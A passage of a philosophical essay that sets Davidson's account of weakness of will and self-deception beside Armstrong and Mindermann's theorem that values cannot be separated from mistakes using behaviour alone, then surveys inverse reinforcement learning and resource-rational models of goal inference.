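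Davidson replied that a part is only a group of the person's own attitudes, which we pick out by what they cause and what they give reasons for. Anna made the judgement, and Anna accepted the drink. This answers Sartre, but other philosophers have divided the mind in ways that are more open to his objection. Henden, in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, compares Davidson's version with those of Sebastian Gardner and Pears:

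| Whose version | What makes something a separate part | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | It causes a mental state or act that it does not justify | Perhaps only until the person has acted |
| Gardner | Its attitudes hold together around a goal and stay apart from the rest | About as long as the goal does |
| Pears | It can plan, and a belief that should have prevented the irrational state or act fails to do so | Longer than the act |

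The parts of the mind that Pears describes can distract or manipulate the rest of it, as one person might manipulate another. This makes them the most like small people, so the objection is strongest against them.

Davidson avoids it, but in doing so he makes the garden example less useful. The example is easy to understand because it involves two people, each with a whole mind and a separate life. The less the parts of Anna's mind resemble people, the less the example tells us about her.

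Henden argues that the example doesn't require a division. The gardener's wish affects the visitor indirectly, through the flower, so it is not the visitor's reason. Similarly, Anna's desire for wine might lead her to ignore the principle of continence, and ignoring it might then lead her to accept the drink. This explanation needs several causal steps, but they can all occur in one undivided mind.

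Davidson could ask how Anna's desire makes her ignore the principle, since it gives her no good reason to. Henden would answer that mental causes often work without giving reasons, as when humming a tune brings back a name, and that this doesn't require a divided mind. Ota (太田, 2005), in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか* ("How are irrational beliefs explained?"), reports a similar example from Alfred Mele. A man overcomes his fear of flying by telling himself that he is only off to visit a friend who lives nearby. The thought calms him but gives him no reason to think flying is safe. Ota thinks that saying "another self" had calmed him would only be a figure of speech.

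### Which side is the desire on?

John Heil, who gave the example of the man who insults Wayne against his better judgement, also thought that Davidson's model became absurdly complicated once anyone worked out its details. He pointed out that a desire to insult Wayne is a reason for intending to insult him, so the desire can't be the cause that is not a reason. Heil inferred that this cause must combine the desire, the judgement that it would be better not to insult Wayne, and the principle of continence. But it is hard to believe that the man's judgement against insulting Wayne helps to cause the insult.

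Amen agrees that this picture is implausible but denies that it is Davidson's. On Amen's reading, the desire and the intention are on opposite sides of a boundary in the mind, so the desire causes the intention without acting as a reason for it, and nothing else needs to be part of the cause.

This removes the absurdity, but if the desire to insult Wayne isn't a reason for the intention, we no longer know what the man saw in insulting him. Davidson held that every intentional act has such a reason. He also said that the intention of someone who acts against their own judgement has its own supporting desires and beliefs.

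Carlos's case suggests a better place to divide the mind. His desire isolates the requirement of total evidence, so by analogy the desire to insult Wayne would isolate the principle of continence. That desire can then be a reason for the man's intention but a mere cause of his failure to follow the principle. Amen comes close to this when he puts the principle and the intention in different parts of the mind.

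Even in this form, the division explains less than it may seem to. Davidson drew his boundaries where reason relations break down, so saying that Anna's judgement failed to guide her *because* there was a boundary only repeats that it failed. Davidson partly conceded this. He called boundaries "conceptual aids" to describing irrationality coherently, and said that introspection does not reveal them and that we would still want to know why the double structure developed.

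Zina Ward similarly writes in the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* that a view of this kind "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on." For a partition to explain Anna's act, there would have to be evidence for it besides the act itself. Emotions may provide some. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later writers who stress the role of emotions in akrasia have taken up Davidson's idea of partly independent sub-systems. If fear or anger regularly worked in partial isolation from the rest of a person's thinking, that would be evidence for a division that didn't depend on the lapse it was meant to explain.

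### Charity against division

Davidson wrote that there is "no question" that partitioning the mind conflicts with the principle of charity. An interpreter looks for consistency, but dividing Anna's mind is meant to let inconsistent attitudes exist in it together. He replied, as he did about incoherence in general, that the conflict is a matter of degree.

Gozzano thinks this reply underestimates the problem. By holism, Carlos's belief that he will pass and his belief that he will fail each need many other beliefs around them, about tests, examiners and cars. Gozzano argues that if the two beliefs are in different parts of his mind, we have to attribute two whole networks of beliefs to Carlos, each with its own principles of reasoning. Since anyone may be irrational about almost anything, we would all need spare networks ready for every irrational belief we might come to hold.

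The overlap between the parts resolves much of this. Davidson said that Carlos's two beliefs must belong to a "vast and identical" network of beliefs about tests, because otherwise they would not contradict each other. Carlos needs only one set of beliefs about cars. The parts differ in the conflicting beliefs and whatever directly supports them.

The principles are more difficult. Davidson required each part to be more rational than the whole mind, but he also said that self-deception isolates the requirement of total evidence. Carlos's belief that he will pass would then be in a part where this requirement has no influence, but Davidson held that no thinker can lack it. Davidson could say that Carlos applies the requirement to everything except his driving test. That is plausible, but then "a part of Carlos's mind" seems to mean little more than "a subject on which Carlos doesn't follow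 his own principle".

Ota also argues that division conflicts with holism and doesn't remove the paradox's first horn, concealed rationality. If an irrational belief is consistent with everything else in its own part of the mind, it is rational there. We have then explained the belief by finding a part where it makes sense, which is what we were trying to avoid.

Davidson can reply that irrationality belongs to the whole person. Two people can disagree while each is consistent, but when the same disagreement occurs within Carlos, he is breaking his own principles. This is a good reply as long as the parts of the mind are not agents with verdicts of their own.

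In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014), Jeff Sebo argues that someone whose beliefs and preferences vary between contexts can rationally make one best judgement for "me" and another for "part of me". The person can then act on the second, less comprehensive judgement. Sebo concludes that akratic acts are often, but not necessarily, irrational. If Anna's sociable side judges a second drink best and she can rationally act on that judgement, her drink may have been reasonable.

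### Desires stronger than their ranking

The main rival to Davidson's division is Mele's idea that a desire can be stronger than the person's ranking of its object, which keeps the mind in one piece. Suppose we could measure both ranking and strength on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Anna's option | How highly she ranks it | How strongly it moves her |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at one drink | 7 | 5 |
| Have a second | 4 | 6 |

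Anna judges it better to stop, but she has the second drink because her desire for it is stronger. Davidson's P2 rules this out, because it implies that anyone who judges one action better than another also wants to do it more. Without P2, we don't need to suppose that she secretly judged it better to accept the drink.

Mele's account therefore allows for Sam's case, which Davidson's 1970 solution left out. *On Two Solutions to Akrasia* (Berkich, 2006) mentions an even more extreme possibility that Davidson's solution also leaves out, in which someone acts against both her best judgement and her intention to follow it.

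Mele's account seems to avoid concealed rationality, since Anna's act still conflicts with her ranking, however strong her desire was. Ota makes a similar point about belief, using Heil's example of parents who believe their child is innocent of a crime despite strong evidence of guilt. They want it to be true because the alternative is unbearable. Ota allows that this desire can be their reason for believing it, but the belief is still irrational because it goes against their evidence.

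She then considers the objection that her account repeats Davidson's, because the parents' distress causes their belief without supporting it. She replies that the distress turns their attention away from the evidence, which lets their wish, rather than the distress itself, serve as their reason. But the wish is still not evidence that the child is innocent, so she and Davidson are closer than she suggests. Their remaining disagreement is about whether to add a boundary within the mind.

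It is less clear that Mele escapes the other horn, mere incoherence. We have to know how Anna ranks her options without inferring this from what she does. Tenenbaum notes that it isn't obvious why we must attribute the relevant judgement to someone who acts akratically. Philosophers often assume that the person would sincerely agree with it if asked, but she might be confused or self-deceived, or have changed her mind.

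Strength raises a similar problem. If our only evidence that Anna's desire was stronger is that she acted on it, its strength doesn't explain why she did. Mele needs other evidence, such as Anna repeatedly glancing at the bottle or reliably finding a drink harder to refuse once it is in front of her.

We can often get evidence of both kinds for a single lapse. But if Anna's motives failed to match her rankings in nearly everything she did, we would soon doubt that these were her rankings. So Mele can explain particular lapses while avoiding both horns, but only because most of Anna's rankings do guide her. The second horn limits how often he can use this explanation, just as it limits how finely Davidson can divide a mind.

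Mele's account also makes the division unnecessary for ordinary akrasia, unless we accept Amen's premise that intending an act means judging it better. The case for some kind of boundary is stronger in self-deception, where a person holds two beliefs that they could not both keep if they considered them together. Differences in the strength of his desires might explain why Carlos avoids comparing his beliefs, but they don't describe his state of mind while he avoids it.

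### Changing one's own desires

Davidson ended his 1982 essay by admitting that his scheme also fits people's admirable efforts to change desires they disapprove of. Suppose Anna decides she is too fond of wine. She stops keeping it at home and takes up an evening class, and after a year she no longer much wants it.

Her disapproval caused her desire for wine to fade, but it was not a reason to find wine less appealing. Wine still tastes as good to her, and her disapproval came from other things she values, such as her health and her mornings. Davidson concluded that self-reform, like akrasia, involves a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes, and that a theory unable to explain irrationality could not explain self-improvement either.

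A person can be divided between two sets of values without being irrational. When Anna held out her glass, her desire for wine made her ignore her judgement about what was best. She was acting on that judgement when she set out to want wine less.

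## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

Suppose a machine can predict everything Anna will ever do, including whether she will hold out her glass at any dinner, with any host, on any kind of day. It still has to determine which of these acts serve her values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect prediction so that a shortage of data can't explain a failure, and then prove that the machine can't separate her values from her mistakes using behaviour alone.

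### Any values fit any behaviour

In their model, a person faces a range of situations, each with a limited number of possible acts, and rewards run from −1 to 1. A planner has to return a policy for any reward function, so Anna's planner specifies what she does given her actual values and what she would do if she cared only about sleep, or only about wine.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. With this planner, Anna would buy, drink and refuse the same things whether she loved wine or hated it, so her behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

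The theorem holds because a planner specifies what Anna would do under every reward function she could have had, but we only see what she does under the one she has. Nobody can give her another person's values and watch what she does next. If we offer her $50 to decline a drink, we only see her policy in one more situation, and we learn something from her response only if we assume she wants the money.

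Watching her in more environments doesn't help either, because if the planner is unknown, an observer can always adjust it to fit the new behaviour. More environments do help with an optimal agent, because a reward function that fits its behaviour in one environment will often fail in another.

The same gap appears when we write the problem in terms of probability. To judge how strongly Anna's policy π supports a reward function R, an observer has to average over planners *p*:

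$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

P(*p*) is the probability of each planner before any behaviour is observed. The sum can't be calculated without it, and it can't be learned from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

Armstrong has a simpler example of the same problem. An agent can press either of two buttons, and an outsider can press a third. The agent keeps pressing its first button until the outsider presses the third, then switches to its second, and switches back when the outsider presses again. It may value pressing the first button, in which case the outsider sometimes makes it go wrong. It may value pressing the second, or it may value pressing whichever one the outsider's last press selected. We know the agent's whole program but still can't tell which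 of these it values.

### Four readings of the same two acts

Consider just two of Anna's choices. At the shop she can buy water or wine, and she buys water. At dinner she can accept a second drink or decline it, and she accepts. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" decompositions, which anyone can construct from a policy without knowing anything else about the person:

- **The greedy pair.** The reward function gives 1 to whatever Anna does and 0 to everything else. Her planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
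- **The indifferent pair.** The reward function gives 0 to everything. Her planner produces her actual policy regardless.
- **The reversed pair.** The reward function gives −1 to whatever Anna does and 0 to everything else. Her planner picks the act with the lowest immediate reward.

On the ordinary reading, Anna values water more than wine at the shop and values stopping more than a second drink at dinner, and accepting the drink is a lapse. Here are the rewards on each reading, with Anna's actual choices in bold:

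| | Greedy | Indifferent | Reversed | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop: buy water** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Shop: buy wine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Dinner: accept** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Dinner: decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What the planner picks | Highest reward | Water and the drink, whatever the rewards | Lowest reward | Highest reward, except when a host is pouring |

In every column, the planner and the rewards together produce water at the shop and a second drink at dinner. Seeing Anna make these choices a thousand times would not favour one column over another.

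*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) notes that a planner and reward function together contain strictly more information than the policy does. If all four readings were equally likely, an observer who knew Anna's policy perfectly would still be missing two bits, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The paper also assumes that anyone who knew both her policy and her planner could deduce what she values, but if she had the indifferent planner, knowing it would reveal nothing about her values.

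The differences matter when a machine helps Anna. Suppose it does her shopping and can quietly ask the host not to refill her glass. It is meant to get her what she values without copying her mistakes.

| Reading | At the shop | At dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Buy water | Let the host pour |
| Indifferent | Nothing to choose between | Nothing to choose between |
| Reversed | Buy wine | Keep the bottle away |
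| Ordinary | Buy water | Keep the bottle away |

The only combination missing from this table is buying wine and letting the host pour. If we reverse both the rewards and the planner of the ordinary reading, the result still fits Anna's behaviour, and this combination is best. So each of the helper's four options is right on some reading.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly this could turn out. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best available policy would. Whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the worst possible:

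$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Anna's two choices show where the half comes from. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so a helper can lose at most 2 in each situation, or 4 in total. If the best and worst plans differ by 4 under one reward function, they swap places under its negative. Whatever the helper does, its regrets on these two functions add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more. A helper that tossed a coin in each situation would lose at most 2 on average. If every reward function remains possible, studying Anna can't give the helper a better guarantee than tossing a coin.

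This result concerns the worst case. A helper that could dismiss the reversed pair as absurd would do much better, but it would need a reason for doing so.

The ordinary reading also has a danger, because a machine that models Anna as irrational can get her more of what she values by making decisions for her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination, so nothing in it counts against this.

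### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Many hypotheses fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference tends to favour the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. The argument has four steps:

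1. Anyone who has a planner and reward function that fit Anna can recover her policy by running one on the other. This takes only a few extra instructions, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each degenerate pair takes only a few instructions to build from the policy. For the greedy pair, they are roughly "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to the rest, then pick the highest".
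3. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the rewards turns any reading into its opposite. So a sensible reading and its opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible reading is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's values and errors would have to specify the size of this bias and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about rationality also vary. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem,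 and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the case. The shortest description of everything Anna does may be one that uses her actual motives and weaknesses, much as the shortest description of the planets' movements uses a few laws and a set of starting positions. The ordinary reading would then be about as simple as the degenerate pairs. Simplicity still couldn't single it out, because it would be tied with those pairs and with its own reversal.

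A different weakness of the proof is that complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible reading is the single character "0" and every other reading takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a reasonable one can briefly express operations like "pick the highest" and "reverse the sign". This seems fair, since ordinary languages can. But "about as simple" still allows a difference of some fixed number of bits. Simplicity priors typically halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a gap of 10 bits makes one reading 1,024 times more probable than another. In a given language, simplicity might therefore favour the ordinary reading after all. It would be odd, though, if what Anna values depended on whether her observer's programming language had a shorter command for "highest"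 than for "lowest".

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent pair still has low complexity because its planner doesn't use the rewards. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, since one of the two is already trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the two to be equally complex excludes the three pure pairs, but a combination that uses the greedy pair for half of Anna's life and the indifferent pair for the other half could still meet the requirement.

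### The pairs and Davidson's two horns

Armstrong and Mindermann don't mention Davidson, so the comparison isn't theirs, but their pairs are close to the two horns of his paradox.

The greedy pair is the extreme case of concealed rationality. Under it, Anna values whatever she does because she does it, so her regret is zero in every situation and none of her actions count as mistakes.

The indifferent pair also gives her a regret of zero, but this time because she has no goals to fall short of. Davidson's second horn, mere incoherence, also leaves her without goals, but it does so because there is too much disorder, whereas the indifferent pair never attributes any values to her.

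The reversed pair is closer to the disorder Davidson had in mind. On this reading, Anna hates buying water but buys it, hates accepting a second drink but accepts it, and always chooses the available option she least wants.

The principle of charity gives a good reason to reject this. If someone wants to avoid water, she must at least tend to do what she thinks will avoid it. A "desire" that always leads Anna towards the thing she supposedly wants to avoid doesn't function as a desire, and is more accurately called an aversion with the sign changed. Charity also excludes the indifferent pair, if we grant that Anna acts intentionally at all.

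It is less effective against concealed rationality. Davidson could object that the greedy pair's rewards aren't desires either, because they only list acts, whereas a real desire for wine would combine with Anna's beliefs and show up in many situations. But we can easily replace the list with more natural desires. Perhaps Anna enjoys a second drink more than she minds a bad morning, and says that she ought to stop because people approve of moderation. This Anna is coherent and more rational than the Anna who lapses, so an interpreter who wanted to make her as reasonable as possible would prefer this reading.

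The same problem arises if we turn charity into a formula. One suggestion is to favour planners that would do well with most goals they might be given. This counts against the reversed planner, which does badly with almost any goal, and the indifferent planner, which succeeds only by luck. But it also counts against the ordinary reading, because a planner that never lapses does better than one that lapses when a host is pouring.

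A charitable interpreter may also be unable to tell which of two opposite desires a person has. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting as though he does. She calls his bet. She may want money, and believe from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the cards. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Unlike the reversed pair, neither interpretation makes Alice irrational, because each gives her a different belief about Bob's cards as well as a different desire.

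Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice to show what might settle the matter. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Someone who could read the program would know which Alice it described, provided that a variable named "probability of winning" really stands for her probability of winning. With a human brain, they would first have to work out what the equivalent of each variable stands for.

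### Is there a hidden fact to find?

The theorems assume that Anna has one true reward function and that a helper who acts on a different one does worse by the true one. Davidson rejected that kind of assumption about attitudes in general. He thought that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a person's beliefs and desires is all there is to learn about them.

Davidson would regard the degenerate pairs as poor interpretations of Anna, not as rival theories about something inside her. The first theorem would not have surprised him, since he already held that we can learn someone's attitudes from their behaviour only if we interpret it by rational norms. If two interpretations satisfied every norm equally well, he would say there was no fact about which was correct, so a helper could not get it wrong and there would be no regret to calculate.

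That doesn't make the helper's decision easier. It still has to let the host pour or keep the bottle away, and Anna may well object to its choice the next morning. If there is a hidden reward function, the helper lacks information that a good enough brain scan might provide, but if Davidson is right, it lacks a standard for choosing between readings. Armstrong and Mindermann are not entirely consistent on this. They calculate regret as if a true reward function existed, but they explain what makes a decomposition reasonable by its agreement with human judgements about rationality, and Davidson could accept most of that explanation.

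### Where the missing premises might come from

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for a premise that can't be inferred from observation alone, about what people are likely to value or what counts as approximately rational. Examples are that people who want something tend to pursue it, and that what someone does while drunk is weaker evidence of what she values.

People make such assumptions constantly. The guests at Anna's dinner would probably agree on who is enjoying the evening and who has had too much. The theorem also applies to human observers, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share premises, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation.

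Inferring preferences from behaviour can work very well where these premises are safe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million trips on Google Maps to infer how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery. The quality of the recommended routes improved by 16–24%. We can reasonably assume that a driver wants to reach her destination and mostly knows how, but we have no equally safe assumption about someone who drinks a second glass of wine.

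Researchers have argued online about whether a machine could learn the shared premises from people. The idea is attractive because the machine would need to learn them only once. If it knew how people interpret each other, it could apply the same method to anyone. How people interpret each other is also a fact that psychologists can study.

The obvious objection is that the theorem also applies to the other guest. Suppose he says that Anna didn't really want the drink. His remark is behaviour too, and it can be decomposed in different ways. He may be giving his honest opinion, flattering her or making a mistake. His behaviour is no better a guide to how he infers values than Anna's behaviour is to what she values.

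Defenders of the idea can reply that the theorem concerns only behaviour, and that researchers could look inside a person as they could read Alice's program. If neuroscientists could find where a person's brain represents possible outcomes and marks them as better or worse, they would have evidence that her policy doesn't contain. But they would still need assumptions about which representations express her own preferences. When Anna imagines how her host feels, for example, her brain represents the host's likes and dislikes. Neuroscientists are also a long way from being able to identify a person's preferences in this way.

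Studying how people judge each other could show which premises they share. This would be a real advance, because one set of premises would replace a separate guess about every person. But it wouldn't show that the shared premises are correct. Building them into a machine would mean assuming that people's ordinary judgements about wants and mistakes are either reliable or part of what we mean by "values". That is also a normative assumption, though a fairly attractive one.

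### Keeping every reward function that fits

A more cautious approach is to keep every reward function that is compatible with all the observed behaviour, rather than choose one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, using behaviour from several imperfect people who share the same goals. Someone has to specify in advance how far short of the best each person's behaviour could fall.

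In a simplified example, let *x* be how much better stopping is than having a second drink, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose we declare that Anna's choice falls short of the better option by at most 0.3. She accepts the drink, so *x* can't be more than 0.3. Ben shares her values, and we declare that his choice falls short by at most 0.1. He declines, so *x* can't be less than −0.1. Together, these limits put *x* between −0.1 and 0.3.

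Adding more people never makes this set larger, and Kim and colleagues work out exactly when it gets smaller. They also prove that it can converge on the right answer in two kinds of case. In the first, some mixture of the observed people comes close to ideal behaviour. In the second, for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one person's behaviour and declared limit rule it out, even if nobody is close to ideal. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where two standard methods, which each choose a single reward function, stay wrong by a fixed amount while the set converges on the right answer.

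These results depend on the declared limits. If Anna's lapse really leaves her 0.5 worse off, a limit of 0.3 excludes the truth, and further evidence cannot correct the error. If we cautiously set her limit at 1, we learn nothing from her accepting the drink. Kim and colleagues assume that none of the limits is too low. So the method also needs a normative assumption, a number for how badly each person fails by her own standards. This assumption is at least explicit, so someone who knows Anna could challenge it.

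The set also always includes a reward function that values every act equally, because any behaviour is optimal under it. This is effectively the same reward function as the one in the indifferent pair. Kim and colleagues have to add further criteria to avoid choosing it.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) relaxes the assumption of optimal behaviour in another way. Its observer watches somebody who is still learning, and assumes only that her mistakes become negligible on average or that she eventually chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The paper proves that the observer can learn her preferences with certain guarantees in some of these cases, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. The approach suits a beginner at chess better than Anna, whose mistakes might not diminish even after 20 years of accepting second drinks.

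### Separating beliefs from preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann's planner includes a person's false beliefs along with her biases. Economists usually treat beliefs separately, and they face the problem that Ramsey's gambles were meant to solve, which is that even a rational person's choices don't determine both her beliefs and her preferences.

Separating what people want from their mistakes is even harder when their choices affect the future. If Anna faces two situations with two possible acts in each, the frequencies of her choices give an observer two numbers. The observer needs to infer nine: four rewards, four beliefs about what each act will lead to, and the rate at which she discounts the future. The discount rate is hard to infer even on its own, since Anna may accept wine because she loves it or because she cares little about tomorrow. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions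 in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) can tell these explanations apart only by restricting what can affect her rewards.

Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of each act's probability always fits perfectly as a reward function. If Anna accepts a second drink 73% of the time, accepting gets a reward of about −0.31 and declining about −1.31. With these rewards and β = 1, the Boltzmann formula returns 73% and 27%. This solution resembles the greedy pair, adapted to someone whose choices vary. The rewards also combine what Anna values now with what she expects to happen later. If somebody cancelled her early meeting, these rewards would stay the same, although her choices would probably change.

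Economists get further by adding assumptions, and Rawat and Rust discuss several:

- **Accurate beliefs.** The observer assumes that people's expectations match the real odds.
- **A known reward for one act in each situation.** For example, the observer might set the value of declining a drink to 0. Rawat and Rust warn that this is far from harmless. If Anna minds refusing a sensitive host more than an easygoing one, a model that ignores this can fit her past behaviour perfectly and still get her future behaviour wrong.
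- **Different environments.** If the observer sees someone act in two environments where the same acts have sufficiently different consequences, this can fix her rewards up to a constant.

The last of these is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that more environments don't help, because it assumes that the person maximises her expected reward apart from random variation. That assumption fixes the planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann leave open.

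An observer can sometimes infer people's beliefs from their behaviour by taking their goal as given. In a 2025 study that Rawat and Rust cite, economists assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and inferred what the players believe about the best place to serve.

Without such a premise, the division between belief and preference can be partly a matter of convention. If Anna carries an umbrella whenever the sky is grey, she may believe that grey skies bring rain, or she may just like carrying an umbrella under grey skies. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests whether the beliefs that language models report match their decisions, finds no observable difference between an agent with such a belief and one with such a preference, and counts the pattern as belief by convention.

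*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that an observer can work out both a person's values and how her beliefs vary from one occasion to another, given a suitable set of her choices. The observer first uses her choices between guaranteed outcomes to fix the scale of value. He then offers her a choice between a bet worth 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and a guaranteed outcome worth 0.5. If she prefers the bet on 40% of occasions, then on about 40% of occasions she thinks rain more likely than not. But the proof assumes that she maximises expected value given what she has learned, and it uses her choice probabilities for every possible pair of options.

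The separation can be much harder with a realistic amount of data. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated agents who follow expected value with some random variation. He could estimate accurately how closely they followed it, but he could infer little from their choices under uncertainty about their beliefs and values separately. Adding gambles with known odds, where beliefs no longer matter, narrowed the range of uncertainty about the agents' values by less than 1%, although such gambles should in principle reveal those values.

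*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* estimates both what AI systems value and how they choose badly when they play games about shared resources. The mistakes each system might make come from a fixed list, which includes failing to plan ahead and repeating its last move. A model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, but preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict them.

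Good predictions can't show that the researchers separated values from errors correctly, because a degenerate pair could predict the same choices. But the researchers had told each system what to prioritise, using 24 different profiles, so they could also check the preferences they inferred against these instructions. The two broadly matched, with some exceptions. For Anna, the closest equivalent to the instructions is what she says she wants, which an observer would first have to interpret.

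## Are apparent mistakes good decisions by a mind with limited time and attention?

To infer Anna's values from her behaviour, an observer must assume something about how she turns values into choices. One possible assumption is that people reason roughly as well as their limited time and attention allow. On this view, some apparent mistakes result from trading accuracy for less effort, and an observer who knows how much a person wants to avoid effort can work out what she was trying to achieve.

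The American social scientist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a rational way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it, an idea known as bounded rationality. He thought it was often sensible to *satisfice*, or take the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If the second one pays between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five.

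### What thinking costs

Resource rationality is a more exact version of Simon's idea. It compares ways of deciding by their results and by the effort they take. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes the value of a way of deciding *d* as:

$$V(d) = U(d) - C(d)$$

U(*d*) measures how well things go on average for someone who decides in that way. C(*d*) is the average value of what the person could have done instead with the time, memory and attention used in deciding. The higher V(*d*) is, the more resource-rational the person.

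Suppose Anna is driving to a friend's house. Her usual route takes 20 minutes. Another takes 18, but she would need three minutes with a map to find it.

| | Searching | Driving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set off at once | 0 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Look for a better route first | 3 minutes | 18 minutes | 21 minutes |

If she cares only about time, she does better not to look. An observer who saw only the two routes would think she had wasted two minutes, but she saved one by not looking. If she made the trip twice, looking would be worthwhile, because it would save four minutes of driving.

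But Anna can't know before she searches that the search will take three minutes and save two. If she first had to work out how long to think about the route, that problem might be as hard as finding the route itself. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely have to solve this problem themselves, because they usually already have a solution from evolution, childhood development and learning. Anna may have a habit of not looking for shortcuts on trips she will make only once.

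### How thinking costs help an observer

Suppose an observer sees Anna set off on her usual route without looking at a map. He thinks two explanations are equally likely. Either she cares only about time, or the view on her usual route is worth four extra minutes to her.

If he assumes that she knows both routes and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with values in minutes and β = 1, she would have a 12% chance of taking the usual route if she cared only about time, and an 88% chance if she loved the view. After one such trip, he gives a 12% probability to her caring only about time. After three such trips to different places, this falls to about 0.25%.

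Suppose instead that the observer assumes she is choosing between setting off at once and searching first. Setting off at once is better by one minute if she cares only about time, and by three minutes if she loves the view, since a search would not change her route. The formula gives setting off at once a probability of 73% in the first case and 95% in the second. The observer still gives a 43% probability to her caring only about time after one trip, and 31% after three. Her behaviour is then weak evidence about whether she loves the view, which seems right for someone who has never heard of the other route.

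Economists use a similar idea, called rational inattention. In the models Rawat and Rust describe, a person first chooses what to pay attention to, weighing the benefit of information against the effort of taking it in, and then acts on what she has noticed. Lieder and Griffiths mention people who keep spending as their bank balance falls, although they could check it for free. An observer who assumed these people knew their balance might conclude that they didn't mind running out of money.

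*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that recent proposals in AI safety have adopted resource rationality because the people whose values an AI system should serve have limited minds and may not even have rational preferences.

### Inferring goals from failed plans

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to infer people's goals while allowing for limits on their planning. Earlier methods mostly assumed that people know the best plan and sometimes make mistakes when they carry it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead modelled the mistakes as arising in the planning itself.

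In one of their tests, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, which are behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then is gone. The model of the agent works like this:

1. The agent draws a random search budget, which limits how many positions it will consider. Very long searches are unlikely.
2. It searches for a path to its goal, usually considering the most promising positions first.
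3. When the budget runs out, it follows its partial plan to a promising position.
4. It then plans again from there.

An agent like this can make irreversible mistakes. In one example, it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but an observer who understands how it plans can still tell that the blue gem was its goal.

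The observer starts with many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, drops those that fit the agent's moves badly, and extends the others as the agent continues. Halfway through the agent's path, this method ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases. A standard method that assumed Boltzmann rationality did so in 60%, even though it had advance access to the paths when computing the possible plans. Three-quarters of the way through, the standard method was slightly ahead, at 80%.

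Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to guess the goal in ten of these mazes, six of which involved failed or inefficient plans. The new method's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average guesses, compared with 0.51 for the standard method's. In another test, five people controlled the agent themselves. By three-quarters of the way through their attempts, the new method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell words.

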